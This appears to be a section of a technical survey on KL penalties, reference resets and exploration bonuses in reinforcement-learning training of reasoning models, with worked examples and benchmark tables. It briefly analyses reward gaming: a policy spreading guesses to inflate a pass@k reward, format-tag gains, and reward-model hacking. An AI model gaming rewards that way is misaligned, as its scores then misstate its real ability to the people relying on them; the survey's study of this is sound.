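In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with a reverse-KL penalty, or with no KL penalty, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. The reverse-KL model also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Training computes the penalty only on its own prompts, so nothing directly measures how far the policy has moved on other subjects.

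### Replacing the reference with a newer copy

A KL penalty with a fixed reference penalises all movement since the start of training, including useful changes. Resetting the reference to the current policy brings the penalty back to zero and lets training continue from there. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves that if each round reaches its exact optimum, T rounds at coefficient β produce the same policy as one round at β/T with the original reference. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), so ten rounds at β = 1 multiply them by exp(10), the same as one round at β = 0.1.

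In the earlier example, the reference gives correct answer A 9% of the time, correct answer B 1% and wrong answers 90%. Ten exact rounds at β = 1 end with A at 90% and B at 10%. The ratio stays at 9 to 1, so at the optimum resets don't make B more common relative to A. Resets can also make a loss in B's relative share permanent. If training has drifted to 88.8% A and 1.2% B when the reset comes, the penalty will then pull the policy toward a ratio of 74 to 1.

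Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that the path training takes matters, even if using a small β from the start would lead to the same final policy. In their one-prompt example, the base model needs at most six samples on average to produce a best answer. Ordinary policy-gradient training still makes the best answer exponentially unlikely before its probability recovers, even though the expected reward rises throughout. This happens with exact gradients, and with any strength of penalty towards the base model. A penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is also too weak to prevent this temporary drop in probability.

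Average reward can rise even as the best answer becomes less likely. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 17%, a near miss earns 0.9 and has a probability of 50%, and 33 answers that earn nothing share the rest. One gradient step with a step size of 1 raises the average reward from 0.62 to 0.645. The probability of the near miss rises to 53%, but that of the best answer falls to 16.7%.

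Huang and colleagues' theorem depends on a near miss that earns partial credit. With a 0-or-1 reward and a single prompt, the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer, so the expected reward can't rise while that probability collapses. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to a binary checker. Something similar could happen under a binary reward with many prompts and shared parameters, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

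Their remedy is a strong KL penalty with repeated resets of the reference model, so that each round makes a small, easy improvement. For a simplified policy that learns on top of frozen features, they prove that this keeps the amount of training needed in line with the base model's coverage. In a toy run with a reset every 100 steps, coverage kept improving, while the run with a fixed reference stalled for a long time.

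*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference with a schedule that keeps the original reference and divides β by the round number. Both have the same optimum in every round if the earlier rounds converged. The schedule beat a fixed β, but resets beat the schedule, which suggests that how training reaches the optimum matters. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model was still reliable. The comparison used a learned reward model, so the result may not carry over to an exact checker.

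### Resets in long training runs

Huang and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged reinforcement learning, as an example of GRPO with reference resets. *Scaling Up RL*, a separate NVIDIA report that shares authors with ProRL, describes the practice in detail. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they reset the reference and cleared the optimiser's state. They did this because the KL term could come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates.

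When the first run continued without a reset, its score on Codeforces, a set of programming problems, dropped sharply. After a reset, a second run with the same settings kept improving. Over the full course of training, pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming. Logic-puzzle scores rose by 54.8 points, but part of that gain came from the model learning to put answers inside the required tags.

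These totals don't measure the effect of resets, because later resets coincided with new data, a penalty for unfinished answers and larger groups. The cleanest comparison is between extending the first run and resetting it, but the optimiser changed there too. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the optimum is practically the reference model with its wrong answers removed. A reset could hardly have made that optimum more accurate, so it more likely helped by ending an unstable stretch of training. The report gives only pass@1 and average scores, so it doesn't show whether rare solutions survived.

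Zhang and Zhang isolate the effect of the reference more cleanly. Their method, GGPO, scored an average of 46.58 on five mathematics benchmarks with periodic refreshes and 32.96 with a fixed reference. GGPO trains the policy to match the penalised optimum directly, so it probably depends more on the reference than GRPO does. Among correct answers, it gives more weight to those whose probability has grown least relative to the reference, which protects an answer like B. But each refresh resets all those ratios to 1, erasing the record of which answers had fallen behind.

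*ARMOR* (2026) also reports a higher peak with resets every 80, 120 or 160 steps than with none. It then compared two starting anchors, one from the peak of an earlier run and one from after that run had deteriorated. Training improved from both, but reached a markedly higher level from the better one. This is consistent with the concern about locking in a loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) moves the anchor more gradually, by using a running average of the policy's past parameters.

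### Penalising what the policy has abandoned

Forward KL can penalise the loss of a rare answer less than reverse KL does, even though it averages over the reference model's answers and penalises the policy for abandoning them. In the A and B example at β = 0.1, the forward-KL optimum has A at about 82% and B at 9%. If B then falls to 0.01% and A gains what B loses, forward KL rises by only 0.059, because B had just 1% of the reference's probability, while reverse KL rises by 0.095.

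Forward KL's advantage is its gradient, which at that point pushes B's logit up about 15 times as hard as reverse KL's does. Reverse KL's pull fades as the policy stops producing B, whereas forward KL can use samples from the reference, which still produces B once in a hundred answers. The drawback is that a larger share of wrong answers remains at forward KL's optimum.

Li and colleagues build their method, DPH-RL, on this idea. Before training, the starting model answers every question several times. Questions it nearly always gets right form the mastered set, and the rest form the exploration set. The method then draws one more answer to each mastered question and keeps the question in the mastered set only if that answer is correct.

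During training, questions in the exploration set use the ordinary clipped reward objective without a KL penalty, because anchoring to a model that fails on them would only hinder learning. Mastered questions have no reward term, only a divergence from the starting model computed on the stored answers. With forward KL, this amounts to making the model's own earlier correct answers more probable again, which Li and colleagues compare to rehearsal. Forward KL also removes the need to run a reference model during training. A second version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure with a bounded penalty for abandoning an answer.

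In the reported experiments, DPH-RL achieves higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO on mathematics and on writing database queries, with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and causes less forgetting on other tasks. But DPH-RL changes the direction of the divergence, the questions it applies to and the source of the samples at once, so a comparison with GRPO doesn't show which change helped. Its split between hard and mastered questions is also better suited to preventing forgetting than to preserving variety. It doesn't directly protect rare methods on hard questions, where they might matter most, and it stores only one answer for each mastered question, usually one that uses the most common method.

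### RAPO and a contrary result

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) favor forward KL for a different reason in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*. Under reverse KL, the optimal policy gives zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under the reference model, whereas forward KL with an entropy bonus can give it some. This difference rarely matters in practice, because a softmax model never gives an answer exactly zero probability, and neither penalty helps with answers that are too rare to be sampled.

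RAPO also flattens the reference distribution where rewards are low. It raises the reference probabilities to a power between 0 and 1, then rescales them to sum to 1. The power is near 1 for high rewards and near 0 for low ones. A power of 0.5 turns probabilities of 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%. RAPO therefore pulls the policy towards a more even distribution after failed attempts and towards something close to the original reference after successful ones.

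They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 mathematics problems, without supervised fine-tuning. The figures are pass@1024, in per cent.

| Training | 3B, AIME 2024 | 3B, AIME 2025 | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.6 | 60.0 | 77.7 | 64.6 |
| GRPO, reverse KL | 65.6 | 64.6 | 74.4 | 65.7 |
| RAPO, forward KL only | 66.1 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 80.0 |
| RAPO, with reweighting | 63.0 | 65.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |

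Averaged over the four columns, forward KL alone scores 71%, full RAPO 70% and reverse KL 68%. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and which of the two versions of RAPO scores higher depends on the column. The evidence for reweighting comes mostly from the problems that the base model never solved. On those problems, the 7B model with full RAPO reached 35.0% and 47.9% on the two sets, against 25.0% and 16.6% with reverse KL. The base model scores 0% on them partly because they were selected for its failures, but the comparison between trained models is fairer. RAPO's published procedure also updates the reference after each outer round, so the gain can't be attributed to forward KL and reweighting alone.

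Yao and colleagues found the opposite on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With otherwise matching settings, reverse KL averaged 52.4% pass@16 across six benchmarks, and forward KL averaged 47.8%. Reverse KL led on every benchmark except AIME 2025, where it scored 11.8% and forward KL scored 18.9%. They suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. The extra entropy would matter more at 16 attempts than at 1,024, because each wrong answer uses up a larger share of the attempts.

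### Reshaping the anchor

*SAGE* accepts part of both complaints. It argues that removal invites overfitting and that forward KL spends probability on useless answers, so it keeps the reverse KL and multiplies the reference by a guide function q. The optimum then becomes proportional to

q(y) π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

and a correct answer with a larger q gains on the others. The guide for an answer is the product of one factor per token. The random version varies these factors by chance, and the token version raises them for improbable tokens. The branch version, which did best, uses

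q = 1 + γ max(0, H − τ)

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, with γ = 0.3 and τ = 1.2. A point with entropy 2.2 contributes a factor of 1.3. If B passes through three such points and A through none, the optimum's ratio falls from 9 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

But H depends only on the text so far, so every possible next token at a branching point gets the same factor. The guide therefore favours answers that pass through many uncertain points, but doesn't favour the rarer option at any of them. *SAGE* illustrates the method with a common and a rare solution whose first tokens have entropies of 0.1 and 5.0. Both tokens follow the same prompt, so the formula would give them equal entropies. The example also uses a γ of 30, a hundred times the value in the main experiments.

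The branch version improved on GRPO by 1.8 points at pass@1 and 1.5 at pass@256, or roughly 1.1 and 1.7 standard errors, again assuming independent benchmarks. It scored higher than forward KL at pass@1 and almost the same at pass@256. Adding the branch guide to DAPO raised pass@256 from 69.6% to 71.2% and pass@1 from 26.4% to 26.7%. But the DAPO baseline had no KL penalty, so this test can't separate the effect of adding an anchor from the effect of reshaping it.

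Other tests were less favourable. On Minerva, GRPO raised the 7B model's pass@1 from 13.5% to 17.0% but cut its pass@256 from 57.2% to 47.7%. With the branch guide, they were 17.2% and 48.3%, so most of the loss in pass@256 remained. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, pass@1 rose from 42.9% before training to 44.9% with GRPO and 45.2% with the guide, while pass@64 fell from 77.8% to 77.1% and 77.4%. There are some signs of wider variety with the guide. Keywords for proof by contradiction appeared in 3.3% of the guided model's correct AIME solutions, compared with 0.8% for GRPO, and the guided model did better at every k on logic puzzles unlike its training data.

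### When two runs labelled "KL" differ

With GRPO, subtracting the KL penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss can make a model collapse, as happened to all three of Yao and colleagues' models. Suppose all eight answers are correct, and the penalty lowers the reward by 0.001 for four of them and by 0.002 for the others. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if four answers were right and four wrong. Shah and colleagues found a penalty in the reward stable and effective, but they used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

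A penalty in the loss has a different fault. It charges each token for its own departure from the reference but ignores how that token changes the text that follows, and so the penalties still to come. Yao and colleagues correct this by computing GRPO's advantage from the checker's reward alone and then subtracting

β Σ ln[π/π_ref]

summed from the current token to the end of the answer. If three tokens have log-ratios of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.7, their corrections are 1.0β, 0.5β and 0.7β. This is the "future KL" of the earlier table. It gained almost 11 points over the ordinary penalty on the 30B model and lost nearly two on the 4B model.

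The estimator also matters. Shah and colleagues showed that K3 acts as a forward KL on each token when it is used in the loss, which is how *Scaling Up RL* uses it. *SAGE* also uses K3. If it does so in the loss, as GRPO code usually does, its "reverse KL" baseline already acted as a forward KL on each token, which could explain why the two directions scored so similarly. The branch guide would then also work differently from its derivation. Because q is the same for every next token, the guide would only strengthen the pull towards the reference's next-token distribution wherever the model is uncertain.

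RAPO's forward KL has a similar problem. Deng and colleagues estimate it from the current policy's answers, so the estimate includes no samples of an approach the policy no longer produces. Differentiating their estimator in the loss also gives each token a weight of u ln u, where u is its reference probability divided by its current one, whereas the true forward-KL gradient has a weight of u − 1. For a token that is a hundred times less likely under the reference than under the current policy, the weights are −0.05 and −0.99, so RAPO barely discourages tokens that are very unlikely under the reference. This may help exploration, but it differs from the effect of true forward KL.

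These details could explain much of the disagreement between RAPO and Yao and colleagues about forward KL. They can't explain why the ordinary penalty helped Yao and colleagues' 4B model but hurt their 30B model, because both comparisons used the same method. They also don't bear directly on DPH-RL, whose penalty uses samples from the starting model and doesn't apply to hard questions. A test of whether the direction of the divergence matters in DPH-RL would need to keep the same split of questions and use a correctly computed reverse KL on the mastered set.

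## Training signals that keep a model trying different solutions

A KL penalty can slow the loss of methods the reference model already uses, but it doesn't reward trying a different one. Other training signals are meant to encourage such exploration, as are entropy bonuses, looser clipping and inverse-probability scaling. These other signals variously reward or protect an answer that was unlikely under the policy, an answer that differs from others sampled for the same problem, a rare token, or a set of attempts that includes a success.

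Paraphrases are a good test of training signals meant to keep a model trying different solutions. A model that solves the same equation twice by factoring, changing only the wording, has tried one method, but many measures of difference would count the two answers as distinct.

### Paying for surprise

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, treat surprise as a sign that training has rarely visited that part of the policy's distribution. Their method, curiosity-driven exploration, gives an answer of T tokens the bonus

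B = −(1/T) Σ ln π(oₜ)

where π(oₜ) is the probability of each token given the text before it. B is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, hence the name "perplexity bonus". The total reward is

r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the checker's reward, α scales the bonus, κ sets a cap, and ω is a weight that usually falls during training. The cap stops the policy from making up for poor answers with strange ones.

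Suppose two of eight answers are correct, a familiar one with B = 0.2 and an unusual one with B = 0.6. With α = ω = 1 and κ = 2, the bonus is capped at 0.5 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the rewards are 1.2, 1.5 and six zeros. GRPO gives the familiar answer an advantage of +1.46, the unusual one +1.97 and each wrong answer −0.57. Without the bonus, both correct answers would get +1.73.

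With a 0-or-1 reward, the cap removes the bonus from wrong answers, so eight failures still give the policy no training signal. If errors earn −1 instead, a confident error with B = 0.2 scores −0.8, while a hesitant one with B = 0.6, capped at 0.5, scores −0.5, so training pushes the confident error down harder. Dai and colleagues prove that the perplexity bonus favours surprising answers among the correct ones and penalises confident answers among the wrong ones. With the cap in place, the second effect occurs only if errors have a non-zero reward.

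Odd phrasing can earn this bonus more easily than a new method can. A policy may start a different method with one unlikely token and then continue with likely ones. In a 1,000-token answer, a single token with a probability of 1% adds only 0.005 to B, while slightly unusual wording throughout can add much more. The problem is worst when all eight answers are correct, because GRPO then magnifies tiny differences in the bonus, as it does with a KL penalty in the reward.

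For PPO, the bonus comes from the critic, the network that predicts the reward. Dai and colleagues give it several output heads and train each on a different random subset of the answers. The heads' predictions should differ most on unfamiliar text, so their standard deviation becomes the bonus. For predictions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the bonus is 0.22. The method adds it to the token's advantage, again with a cap. If the cap is a third of the advantage's size, an advantage of 0.3 can rise to at most 0.4, and one of −0.3 to at most −0.2. A token with an advantage of zero gets no bonus, even if the predictions differ widely.

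They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-Math-17K. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20.8 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| GRPO, perplexity bonus | 23.3 | 23.5 | 50.6 |
| PPO | 17.8 | 17.5 | 46.5 |
| PPO, 4 heads | 21.5 | 21.5 | 48.5 |
| PPO, 16 heads | 20.5 | 20.0 | 48.6 |

Dai and colleagues summarise the AIME gain as about 3 points. That is less than one problem on either test, and the table has no error bars, so the gain is promising but uncertain. With the perplexity bonus, pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%.

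The gain depended on the schedule for ω. Keeping the bonus on throughout training left the average at 48.2, the same as plain GRPO, and lowered pass@16 on both AIME sets. The best of four schedules kept the bonus strong early on and then removed it abruptly. Dai and colleagues used that schedule for their main result, but they compared the schedules on the same benchmarks, so the reported gain is probably slightly too high.

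They also tracked the perplexity of right and wrong answers during training. Under plain GRPO, right answers at first had lower perplexity than wrong ones, meaning the model was more confident in them, as measured by token probabilities. The gap then shrank and vanished, which they call calibration collapse. Jin and colleagues also saw the gap shrink in a different Qwen model. With the perplexity bonus, the gap lasted throughout training.

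Dai and colleagues credit this to the penalty on confident errors, but that explanation depends on how the checker scores errors. If errors earn 0, the capped bonus applies only to correct answers and favours those the policy had lower confidence in, which should narrow the gap.

### Paying for novelty

A novelty bonus compares an answer with other answers, whereas surprise depends only on the policy's own probabilities. Dai and colleagues first tried a count-based version of the novelty bonus, which turned each answer into a vector, sorted the vectors into cells, and counted how many landed in each cell. Most answers landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts were a poor guide to which reasoning was new.

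Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the model's internal activations instead. They average the last-layer activations over all the tokens of an answer to get a vector h, and compress it to 512 dimensions. The novelty of h relative to earlier vectors h₁, h₂ and so on is

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. Novelty is higher in directions that earlier answers cover less. If three earlier answers share one unit vector and λ = 0.1, another copy has a novelty of 1/3.1, or about 0.32, while a unit vector at right angles to it has a novelty of 10.

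Tuyls and colleagues' method, RepExp, draws a large pool of answers at test time, picks one at random, and then repeatedly adds the most novel of the rest. Only the selected answers go to the checker. The researchers compared RepExp with random selection from the same pool by counting how many answers had to be checked before a correct one was found. By this measure, RepExp was over 50% more efficient for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems, a programming test and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. The model still has to generate the whole pool, so RepExp doesn't save computation and is most useful where checking is expensive, as in laboratory work.

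In training, Σ includes every answer in the group, which keeps the bonus between 0 and 1, and the reward becomes r + β times the bonus. Suppose a group has three copies of correct answer A, one correct answer B and four identical errors, and the vectors for these three kinds of answer are at right angles to each other. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the bonuses before multiplying by β are 0.32 for each A, 0.91 for B and 0.24 for each error. The advantages are +0.86 for each A, +1.38 for B and −0.99 for each error, whereas plain GRPO would give +1 to each correct answer and −1 to each error. The total advantage of the three As is still nearly twice that of B, compared with three times under plain GRPO.

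A paraphrase can get much of this bonus. Suppose three answers share a vector, and a fourth uses the same method in different words, so its vector has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with theirs. At λ = 0.1, the bonus is 0.24 for an exact repeat, 0.68 for the paraphrase and 0.91 for a vector at right angles to the shared one. The paraphrase gets about two-thirds of the increase over an exact repeat that a new method would get. At λ = 1, it gets only about a quarter. How well the signal works therefore depends on λ and on whether the activations reflect the method more than the wording.

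The evidence that the vectors capture more than wording is indirect. The gains at test time suggest that they do, because otherwise novel answers should be no more likely than random ones to include a correct solution. But RepExp gave no benefit or did harm with weak models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It also did no better than random selection when the answers were sampled at high temperature. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers look novel without being any more likely to be correct.

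Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RepExp, which adds the bonus to GRPO. On AIME 2024, RepExp's pass@80 matched the pass@256 of plain GRPO. At large k, plain GRPO fell below the untrained model's pass@k, while RepExp matched or exceeded it, with small losses at low k. RepExp's answers were less probable under the original model, which Tuyls and colleagues take as a sign of new behaviour. Unusual wording would lower that probability too, so the pass@k result is better evidence.

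Wrong answers can receive this bonus, unlike the capped perplexity bonus under a 0-or-1 reward. This gives the policy a training signal when all eight answers fail, but it can also reward nonsense. If seven failures are alike and one differs, the different one gets an advantage of +2.65 for any positive β, assuming GRPO divides by the standard deviation as usual. A single correct answer among seven errors would get the same advantage. The bonus also compares answers only within the current batch, so a method that appears once in every group still counts as novel each time.

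### Protecting rare tokens

A new line of reasoning often begins with a word such as "wait", "however" or "perhaps". *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls these tokens reasoning sparks and reports that GRPO makes the model sample them less often at low probability. By the end of training, the model mostly writes "wait" where it was already nearly certain to do so, and the word no longer starts a different line of reasoning.

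Raising entropy everywhere is a poor remedy because it also raises the probability of tokens that make no sense in context. Suppose the next token is "so" with a probability of 90%, "wait" with 5%, and one of five irrelevant words with 1% each. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 1 has a gradient of 0.126 on the logit of "wait" and 0.041 on the logit of each irrelevant word, or 0.207 for the five together. A real vocabulary has far more irrelevant words. If each token has even a 0.1% chance of being irrelevant, an answer of 5,000 tokens has a 99% chance of including at least one irrelevant word.

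Huang and colleagues' method, Lp-Reg, filters out the tail first. It discards every token whose probability is at most 2% of the most likely token's probability, then rescales the rest to sum to 1. Here the threshold is 1.8%, so the five irrelevant words go, leaving "so" at 94.7% and "wait" at 5.3%. This filtered distribution is the proxy. A forward KL penalty then discourages the policy from dropping tokens that the proxy keeps. The penalty applies only if the sampled token

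- has a probability among the lowest 1% or so in the batch,
- survives the filter, and
- has a negative advantage.

The last condition limits the protection to tokens that training is about to make less likely. Many useful first steps occur in answers that later go wrong.

This protection depends on how old the proxy is. Suppose "wait" appears in a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58. In the on-policy version of Lp-Reg, which builds the proxy from the current policy, the reward term lowers the logit of "wait" by 0.55 and the penalty raises it by only 0.003. The penalty raises the logit of "so" by 0.047, because it moves probability from the discarded tokens to the surviving ones in proportion to their probabilities. In the off-policy version, the proxy comes from the policy that generated the batch. If earlier updates on that batch have already cut "wait" from 5% to 1%, the protection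 is substantial, with the penalty raising its logit by 0.043 while the reward term lowers it by 0.115.

The best results came from the on-policy version, where this protection is weakest. Part of its benefit may come from suppressing the irrelevant tail rather than from directly rescuing "wait". (Code that estimates the KL from the sampled token alone would push "wait" up harder than the exact formula does.)

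The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, with on-policy training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.6 | 57.4 |
| GRPO, entropy bonus | 23.3 | 50.4 |
| Lp-Reg | 52.5 | 60.2 |

These are the best scores reached during training, so they favour methods whose scores fluctuate. For the 14B model, switching plain GRPO from off-policy to on-policy updates raised the score by 6.3 points, more than twice what Lp-Reg then added. Still, the 32B model trained stably with Lp-Reg for 3,000 steps, and the ablations support the filter. When it was removed, entropy exploded and performance collapsed. The highest-entropy tokens were mostly mathematical terms and formatting, and applying the same penalty to them instead of to the least likely tokens also failed.

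However, Lp-Reg only protects words, so a policy can still write "wait" and then repeat the same method. Huang and colleagues report that exploratory words stayed more frequent, but their main results cover accuracy, not pass@k or the number of distinct methods. The filter is also crude, because exploratory words are more probable than irrelevant ones only on average. In the example above, it would remove a useful word with a probability of 1% along with the noise.

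*LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) protects alternatives by limiting how far one update can push any answer. Its loss trains the policy towards a target proportional to π_old(y) exp(A/η), where π_old is the policy that generated the answers, A is the advantage and η sets the strength. With η = 1, an answer with an advantage of +1 stops gaining probability once it is 2.7 times as likely as under π_old, ignoring normalisation. In a test with 50 possible actions and three peaks in the advantage, LAD kept all three peaks. GRPO with a KL penalty had the same optimal policy but ended on a single action, so here too the path of training mattered more than the optimum.

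On six mathematics benchmarks, LAD raised average accuracy from 37.3% to 40.1%. Its pass@16 on LiveCodeBench rose only from 51.3% to 52.0%. LAD can't recover a method that π_old has lost, because its target multiplies the old probability.

### Rewarding a set of attempts

A policy that answers a prompt correctly with probability p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Its gradient is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p

where ∇p is the gradient for ordinary accuracy. At k = 8, the factor in front is 7.5 when p = 1%, 3.8 when p = 10% and 0.06 when p = 50%. At p = 90% it is less than a millionth. The objective therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the policy answers correctly less than about 26% of the time, and almost ignores those it has largely solved. Zhang and Zhang point out that for a rare success, pass@k is about kp. Raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.1 points to pass@1 and about 3 points to pass@32.

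*POPE* (2026) describes ray interference, an effect that this weighting might prevent. Improving the policy on problems it can already solve competes with learning new ones and can make correct answers to the new ones harder to sample.

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin et al., 2025) turns the objective into advantages for GRPO. The method considers every possible set of k answers from the group, gives a set a reward of 1 if it contains a correct answer, and then averages over the sets that each answer belongs to. If two of eight answers are correct and k = 4, then 55 of the 70 sets contain a correct answer. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.52 and each wrong one −0.17, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under standard GRPO.

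The next table shows how much total positive advantage the correct answers in a group of eight receive.

| Correct answers | GRPO | Pass@4 training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 3.46 | 0 |

With eight sampled answers per problem, GRPO makes its largest update when four are correct, and pass@4 training does so when one or two are. If five or more are correct, every set of four includes a correct answer, so the pass@4 update is zero. The update is also zero when all eight are wrong, so pass@4 training can make a rare success more common but can't produce the first one.

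When a model makes k independent attempts at a single prompt, pass@k (the chance that at least one is correct) depends only on p, the chance that each attempt is correct. Variety among the attempts therefore doesn't improve pass@k for a given p, although Chen and colleagues suggest that a clever policy would make its attempts differ. The pass@k gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary correctness gradient, so training still widens the lead of the more common of two correct answers, but the gradient shrinks sooner as p rises.

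Trying different methods can raise pass@k when the policy can't predict which method a problem needs. Suppose factoring solves 60% of such problems and substitution solves the other 40%. Always factoring gives a pass@1 and a pass@2 of 60%. Choosing factoring 60% of the time and substitution otherwise raises pass@2 to 76% but lowers pass@1 to 52%. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves more generally that if the gradients of pass@1 and pass@k conflict, a small enough step that raises pass@k lowers pass@1.

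In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) derive unbiased estimates of the pass@k gradient for any k up to the group size. They trained two models with groups of 16, optimizing either pass@1 or pass@8. The figures are percentages on held-out problems.

| Model and task | Pass@1, trained for k = 1 | Pass@1, trained for k = 8 | Pass@16, trained for k = 1 | Pass@16, trained for k = 8 |
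|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

In mathematics and programming, pass@1 fell by 1.5 to 4 points and pass@16 rose by 5 to 11. On the easier public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an abstract reasoning test, ordinary training stalled, while pass@8 training greatly improved both measures. Part of that gain could come from larger updates, since pass@8 training multiplies updates by nearly 8 when almost every prompt is hard, unless the optimiser cancels the change in scale. In another run, Walder and Karkhanis trained for pass@8 for 1,500 steps and then for pass@1. The final model had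 better pass@k at every k above 1 and no loss at pass@1.

Chen and colleagues also found it useful to do pass@k training first and ordinary training second. On logic and arithmetic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@1 of 12.9% with ordinary training, 17.9% with pass@k training, and 30.8% with pass@k training followed by ordinary training. Much of the gain from 17.9% to 30.8% came from cryptography puzzles, where accuracy rose from 14.0% to 96.9%, and the second stage may have helped simply by adding more training. The 32B model could already learn the task and benefited far less, with corresponding scores of 45.2%, 44.5% and 46.8%.

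They also tested whether pass@k training works merely because it rewards some wrong answers when they are grouped with a correct one. Randomly marking 10% to 50% of the wrong answers as correct made the model worse, so they conclude that rewarding wrong answers isn't enough to explain why the method works.

A policy can game a pass@k reward by spreading its guesses. If a question has ten possible answers and the policy can do no better than chance, always giving the same answer yields a pass@k of about 10% for any k, while guessing evenly among the ten yields a pass@8 of about 57%. Spreading guesses may help in a search with a reliable checker, but it doesn't help someone who sees only one answer.

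### Asking for several answers at once

Independent attempts waste effort on repeats. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) trains the model to consider several possibilities and list K different answers in a single output. The reward is the number of correct answers in the list, and an added format reward discourages repeats. If only one answer is correct, this rewards success within K attempts, but the model can choose its second answer in light of the first. In the example with factoring and substitution, a list with one answer from each method would include a correct answer every time, compared with 76% of the time for two independent attempts.

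If four lists contain 1, 2, 2 and 3 correct answers, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Every token in a list gets the same advantage, so in a list with two correct answers out of three, the wrong answer gets as much credit as the correct ones.

In a second version, the model gives a confidence with each of its K answers, and the reward falls by the average of the K Brier scores. If a model lists tuberculosis at 0.4, pneumonia at 0.3 and bronchitis at 0.3, and only tuberculosis is correct, the reward is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82.

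Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers and compared it with a model trained to give one answer, which they sampled three times. On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, the three-answer model scored 0.79 for covering correct diagnoses, compared with 0.62 for the single-answer model, and used an average of 677 tokens instead of 1,191. But its first answer was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a single answer from the other model. On questions with some of the relevant text removed, the three-answer model had a coverage score of 0.27, compared with 0.17, and its first answer was as accurate as the other model's single answer, at 19%.

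In programming, the accuracy of the first answer rose from 29% to 49%, but the comparison model was weak. Even the untrained model scored 34% when prompted for several answers. The trained model's three programs were nearly always distinct, but Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their syntax trees differ. Replacing a for loop with an equivalent while loop would meet that criterion, so programs counted as different may still use the same algorithm.

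### The signals compared

| Signal | What it preserves | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity bonus | Correct answers the policy found unlikely | Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO: +2.5 points on each AIME set (Dai and colleagues) | Rewards odd wording; no average gain without decay |
| Disagreement between critic heads | Steps whose value is uncertain | Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO: average up about 2 points with 4 or 16 heads (Dai and colleagues) | No bonus where the advantage is zero; little gain with two heads |
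| Novelty of activations | Answers unlike others in the group | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO: pass@80 on AIME 2024 equals GRPO's pass@256 (Tuyls and colleagues) | Paraphrases and incoherent text can look new; can hurt weak models |
| Protection of rare tokens | Plausible but unlikely next words | Qwen3-14B-Base: 60.2% against 57.4% for GRPO in mathematics (Huang and colleagues) | Preserves words, not necessarily methods; filter can remove useful tokens |
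| Matching an advantage distribution | Alternatives the previous policy still had | Six mathematics benchmarks: 40.1% against 37.3% for GRPO (Li and Li) | Can't restore a lost method |
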